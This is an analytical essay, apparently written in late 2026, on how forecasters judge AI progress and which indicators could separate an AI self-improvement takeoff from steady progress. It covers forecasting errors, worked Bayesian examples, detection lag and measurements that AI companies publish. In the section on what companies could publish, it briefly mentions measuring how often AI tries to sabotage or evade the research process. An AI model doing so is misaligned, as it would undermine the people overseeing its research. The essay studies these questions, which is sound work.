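Five predictions are far too few to give a meaningful success rate, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing ones. A prediction can also miss by only a little. Amodei was right about the direction but too early, since AI now writes almost all the code at many companies. Todd finds that company heads were generally only a little too optimistic. Assuming that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

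Forecasters have made errors about AI's effects on the world as well as about benchmarks. They badly underestimated revenue. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Most forecasters were right, however, that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

Forecasts are better divided into those about what AI companies can do mostly by themselves and those that require others to change. A company can raise a benchmark score by training a better model, and customers can buy access to that model in minutes. Replacing radiologists also depends on hospitals and regulators, and forecasts of this second kind have more often predicted change too early.

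### What a run of underestimates can show

Suppose the time horizon is two hours and doubles every four months, but a forecaster expects it to double every seven months. The forecast for one year ahead is 6.6 hours, and the actual figure is 16. For two years ahead, the forecast is 21.5 hours and the actual figure is 128. Every forecast is too low, and by a larger factor the further ahead it is, even though the growth rate never changes.

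The right correction is to use four months instead of seven. Todd describes making much the same mistake. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend of 2024 would last, so he put many of his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one. By the end of the year he had adopted the new pace, and his forecasts became more accurate.

A record of underestimates therefore justifies moving forecasts towards the recent trend, but it isn't evidence that the trend will steepen. If forecasters who already assume the faster pace still repeatedly guess too low, that would suggest a further acceleration, though it wouldn't show that AI had caused it. Past success doesn't guarantee that a forecast's reasoning still holds, either. World population stayed ahead of von Foerster's formula for decades, long after the feedback behind the formula had stopped working.

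The many recent misses are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they are closer to one big surprise than to a dozen independent ones. The forecasts about mathematics, programming and time horizons covered the same two years, and all of them depended on how well reasoning models and coding agents would work. A forecaster who was wrong about that would have been wrong about nearly everything.

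METR's finding about Anthropic is more informative because it concerns the rate of progress and AI's contribution to it. It is good evidence that AI already helps more than most forecasters expected. Naam and Cotra reach opposite conclusions on the separate question of whether that help will grow fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of research.

### Who makes the forecasts?

Heads of AI companies have an interest in predicting rapid progress, because such predictions attract investors, customers and staff. But they also know about models that nobody outside has seen. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than these leaders predicted. Events over the following year were closer to the leaders' predictions than to the panel's.

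The AI Futures Project has a different kind of interest, because its forecasters want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and early dates make that case more urgent. But they have moved their forecasts both later and earlier. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that a company would lay off all its human software engineers to keep had slipped to late 2029. In April he brought it forward to mid-2028, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

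The size of the latest change is a better reason for caution. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had hardly moved and that they were somewhat more confident in them. Less than three months later, they moved the dates much earlier because of one report about one company. They were right to respond to strong new evidence, but another report could move the dates later by just as much.

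Surveys have selection problems too. METR chose its eight experts for their technical research or their experience forecasting AI, and warns that they do not represent the field. People who spend their careers forecasting AI probably thought it would be important before they started. Superforecasters earned their reputations largely on geopolitical questions, where predicting little change is often right, and that habit may have made their AI forecasts less accurate.

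Interests and selection can't explain all the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

Forecasters who agree may also be relying on one another. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, for working with him on significant parts of his essay. The first evidence Patel cites is METR's report on Anthropic, which was also the biggest influence on the AI Futures Project's new dates. If METR has overestimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, both forecasts are probably too early.

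## What would tell a takeoff from steady progress?

METR's report on Anthropic moved some forecasts by more than a year, but a doubling in the pace of progress has at least three possible explanations. It could be a burst within otherwise steady progress, helped by luck or by Anthropic catching up with its rivals. It could be a one-off speed-up, in which AI makes researchers faster and progress settles at a higher rate. Or it could be the start of a takeoff, in which progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding chips and staff.

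The explanations differ mainly in what happens later. Tadepalli defines an explosion by how the growth rate behaves in the long run, which excludes both a temporary rise and a move to a new constant rate. The definition is good, but it is of little use as an early warning because applying it requires long-run data.

### When an observation counts

An observation counts only as far as the explanations predict it differently.

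As an invented example, suppose someone gives steady progress and a one-off speed-up a 40% chance each, and a takeoff 20%. An outside assessor then finds that a leading company's pace has doubled. Suppose this finding had a 10% chance under steady progress, because of noise or a short burst, and a 60% chance under either of the other explanations.

| | Before | Chance of the finding | Product | After |
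|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 40% | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| One-off speed-up | 40% | 60% | 24% | 60% |
| Takeoff | 20% | 60% | 12% | 30% |

The last column is each product divided by the sum of the products, 40%. The chance of a takeoff has risen from 20% to 30%, but only because steady progress now looks unlikely. A one-off speed-up is still twice as likely as a takeoff, as it was before the finding.

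Now suppose the company keeps its computing power and staff level for a year, and its models are still improving faster at the end of the year than at the start. This result might have a 5% chance under steady progress, 10% under a one-off speed-up and 60% under a takeoff. If we start from the probabilities in the last column, it raises the chance of a takeoff from 30% to about 73%.

People who disagree about a takeoff will also disagree about these percentages. But if they agree that an observation is about equally likely under two explanations, they can stop arguing over it and look for evidence that better distinguishes the two.

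### Eight indicators

Leading indicators should change early in a takeoff, while lagging ones change only after its effects have reached finished models or markets.

| Indicator | Steady progress | One-off speed-up | Takeoff | What could mislead | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress with computing power held level | Slows | Jumps, then slows | Keeps speeding up | A stock of easy ideas that lasts a year or two | Leading |
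| Efficiency gains on fixed tasks | Same factor each year | Larger factor, then constant | Factor keeps growing | Methods that pay off only in large models | Leading |
| Interval between successive doublings | Constant | Shortens once | Shortens repeatedly | Rising spending, or a test short of hard tasks | Lagging |
| Generation time | Constant | Shortens once, if at all | Probably shortens until it reaches a floor | Small, frequent releases, or deliberate pauses | Leading |
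| Share of research decisions made by AI | Roughly level | Rises, then stalls | Rises towards 100% | People approving AI's choices without checking them | Leading |
| Labour uplift measured by experiment | Roughly level | Jumps, then grows slowly | Grows faster than research gets harder | Volunteers who won't work without AI | Leading |
| Gap between internal and public models | Roughly constant | Widens once | Keeps widening | Companies holding models back for safety | Leading, but mostly hidden |
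| Chip prices | Fall | Rise, then fall again | Keep rising as supply grows | Shortages and hoarding | Lagging |

The cleanest test would be to hold computing power constant, because its growth is the main rival cause of faster progress. Companies competing for chips are unlikely to do this. As a partial test, they could give one research team a fixed computing budget for a year and report how its results changed as its AI tools improved.

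Efficiency gains were the most important input in Tadepalli's simulations. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple example of how to measure them. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700, an average of about 2.5-fold a year. That average fits any of the three explanations, since yearly gains that rose throughout the period could produce the same total as steady ones. Telling the explanations apart requires a figure for each year.

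Such figures would also have to be very precise. At Tadepalli's central estimate, the loop is only just strong enough to run away, and doubling all the research ever done would eventually raise the growth rate by about 5%. Existing estimates are far less precise than that. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the method behind the ECI, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold.

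Generation time runs from the day researchers start using one model to the day they start using a successor that it helped to build. It is easy to confuse with the time between releases, but a company that ships six small updates a year may still need a year to build a model that makes a real difference to its research. Anthropic's delay to its next training run will probably lengthen its generation time, which could look like steady progress when the company is only being careful.

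Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) has some evidence on research decisions. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

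Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's choice could have been better, so the rise is more informative than the level. The results also cover only how good AI's suggestions were. To measure this indicator, a company would need to record how often AI actually decides which experiments to run and how often people overrule it.

A different problem with labour uplift is that there is no agreed way to convert it into overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that progress would double if researchers worked about 5x as fast, and puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8x. Anthropic had estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, which would be about 40x. An uplift of 8x, even if measured perfectly, could therefore mean that progress had more than doubled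 or had barely sped up. An uplift experiment would be much more useful alongside a measurement of progress at the same company.

Faster progress widens the gap between internal and public models, even if companies always wait equally long before a release. With a three-month wait, the best internal model is about 4 index points ahead of the best public one when progress runs at 15 points a year, and 7.5 points ahead at 30 points a year. In a takeoff the gap would keep growing, making public scores an increasingly poor measure of what the best existing models could do.

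### Signs that fit every explanation

Many of the most popular signs of a takeoff are about as likely under steady progress. Models will keep setting record scores as long as they improve, at any speed. A steadily improving model can also solve many famous problems in a short time once it passes the level of the best mathematicians.

Frequent releases can be misleading, because extrapolating from a short interval can turn a small difference into an enormous yearly rate. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that as one month of progress would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, every year.

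A growth rate that rises every month is much better evidence against steady progress. But Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this can happen without a singularity. A company could also produce the same curve without a takeoff by increasing its spending faster every year.

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Mikhail Burtsev calls rapid growth "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" of a self-amplifying loop. His test uses a measure similar to an epidemic's reproduction number. When it is above 1, gains grow from one development cycle to the next. The loop strength of Cunningham and colleagues has the same threshold.

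Rapid growth is neither sufficient nor necessary for a takeoff. A company can achieve it by adding people and chips while the number stays below 1, and a loop with a number above 1 can still start very slowly. If the number is 1.1 and a cycle takes six months, an extra gain grows by at most 10% per cycle, however much the company spends on research. The gain would take more than three and a half years to double, and for much of that time the loop would be very hard to tell from ordinary progress.

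### How long would a doubling take to detect?

Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, so they knew the right answer. In a typical run, they simulated 600 AI models over ten years, doubled the rate of progress at a chosen date, and generated noisy scores on 30 benchmarks. Each model took only a quarter of the tests. The detection program estimated the models' abilities from the scores alone, fit a line that could bend once at any date, and raised an alarm if the line was steep enough after the bend.

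With a realistic amount of noise, the program detected a doubling within two to three months if all the models sped up. It took longer if only a quarter of them did, as might happen if one company pulled ahead. Speed-ups of four or eight times were hardly easier to detect than a doubling. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, which became about four times as long when noise rose from half the usual level to four times that level.

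The program also raised many false alarms. When the pace had not changed, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Even if it caught every real doubling, an alarm would be only about 2.6 times as likely when the pace had doubled as when it had not changed. By comparison, the assessor's finding in the invented example above was six times as likely under a one-off speed-up or a takeoff as under steady progress. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.

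The simulation was also an easier test than real data in one respect, because its invented history contained exactly one clean bend, the shape the method was designed to detect. On real data, the method found a bend in April 2024, after which the best models improved 1.95 times as fast. A threshold set at a doubling would have narrowly missed this acceleration.

People took much longer than three months to notice that speed-up. (Epoch AI finds a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in METR's time horizons that October.) In March 2025, about a year after the change, METR pointed out a possible speed-up in its original paper on time horizons. In April 2026, about two years after the change, Epoch AI tested it thoroughly by comparing different trends.

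Bostrom's fast takeoff, which lasts minutes to days, would be over before anyone had a second benchmark score. Even a much slower takeoff leaves little time to respond. Suppose the pace of progress rises smoothly to ten times its old level in 18 months, roughly what the September 2026 paper with Hinton and Bengio among its authors projects if nothing else slows progress. The pace doubles after about five and a half months. If a warning comes three months after that, progress is almost three times as fast as at the start, and less than ten of the 18 months remain. Outsiders who see only public models would find out even later.

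The leading indicators matter because a company that counts the decisions its AI makes can see a change without waiting for several new models.

### Todd's five indicators

In spring 2026, soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Todd listed five questions to watch over the next three months. Because he chose them in advance, he could not have picked them to suit the outcome.

| Todd's question | What happened | Sign of acceleration? |
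|---|---|---|
| Where does Mythos land on METR's 80% time horizon? | About 3 hours, half of what he had projected | Mixed |
| Are the next one or two big models above the ECI trend? | Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June, when the trend stood at about 162 | No |
| Does Anthropic's revenue stay on its faster trend or converge with OpenAI's? | By the third quarter its growth had slowed and the gap had narrowed | Mostly no |
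| Can anyone get better estimates of uplift? | METR estimated in November that Anthropic's pace had doubled, mostly because of AI | Yes |
| Do compute prices keep rising? | An H100 cost around $2 an hour in spring and $2.74 in October | Yes |

The time-horizon result is mixed because Todd's projection was so high. He expected Mythos to reach about six hours, although he had estimated only one hour for Opus 4.6, released two months earlier. Mythos reached three hours, which was below his projection but still well ahead of the trend, since going from one hour to three takes more than six months if the horizon doubles every four months. The measurements are too uncertain to support strong conclusions from this result.

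The answer on the ECI also depends on whose version of the index one uses. Todd thought Anthropic's was the better one to watch because it probably includes more of the coding and agent tasks that matter for a feedback loop. Anthropic's pace on that version has roughly doubled.

The uplift estimate changed the assessment most. In the spring, Todd favoured an estimate that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. METR's figure for Anthropic was far higher, but it came well after his three-month period had ended and was not based on an experiment.

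The score is evidence of some acceleration at Anthropic, and weaker evidence of acceleration across the industry. It is much less informative about a takeoff, because all five questions are about whether things are moving faster, and a one-off speed-up could have produced the same answers. Only a rise in chip prices that continued for years would do much to distinguish a takeoff from a one-off speed-up.

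### What companies could publish

Researchers have proposed better measurements, and companies have begun to publish a few of them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) suggests 14, including tests of AI on research tasks, staff surveys, records of how researchers spend their time, and company-wide figures such as headcount. For each one, the paper discusses how hard it would be to collect, how it could mislead and how reluctant companies might be to share it.

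Some possible signs of a takeoff would be fairly easy to track, because a company already knows how many researchers it employs and what share of its research budget goes on computing. A falling headcount or a rising computing share could mean that AI is replacing people's work, but neither is conclusive. If a company spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff, and chip rents rise by half, computing's share goes from 60% to 69% without any automation.

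Other proposals would take more work but reveal more. A company could use software to track how its researchers divide their time, or list the actions its AI systems may take without human approval. It could also run experiments that compare people alone, AI alone and the two together. Several of the 14, such as measuring how often AI tries to sabotage or evade the research process, are mainly about safety. For commercially sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to governments, possibly as industry-wide totals.

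In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a shorter list of measures: how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three and plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

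| Measure | What is public in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of research done by AI | Anthropic's totals, including 1% in March and 26% in August |
| Division of computing power | Anthropic's snapshot |
| Staff estimates of uplift | Anthropic's polls |
| Uplift measured by experiment | METR's trials with programmers outside the AI companies |
| Efficiency gains | Rough outside estimates |
| Pretraining loss over time | Curves from OpenAI and Anthropic |

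Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss record going back to GPT-3.5. He proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

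Loss is useful for predicting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but Kaplan warns that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It could also fail to show a takeoff, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later. If AI sped up progress mainly by improving that stage, the loss curve could stay on its old trend.

The most useful missing figures are close to those that Cunningham and colleagues asked companies for in September: how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient inside the companies, how research spending divides between people, data and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Anthropic's snapshot covers part of this, but only at one point in time. Distinguishing a one-off speed-up from a takeoff requires repeating the same measurements over several generations of models.

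Telling a takeoff from steady progress may also require figures from more than one company, because improvements spread. Burtsev shows that a group of companies can have a self-amplifying loop even if no single company does. Suppose a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain of 0.7 at the same company and 0.4 at its rival, which copies the idea or hires the people behind it. If both start with a gain of 1, each then gets 0.7 from its own work and 0.4 from the other's, or 1.1 in all, and the next round is larger again. An assessor who measured only the loop inside each company would find 0.7 in each and conclude that progress could not amplify itself.
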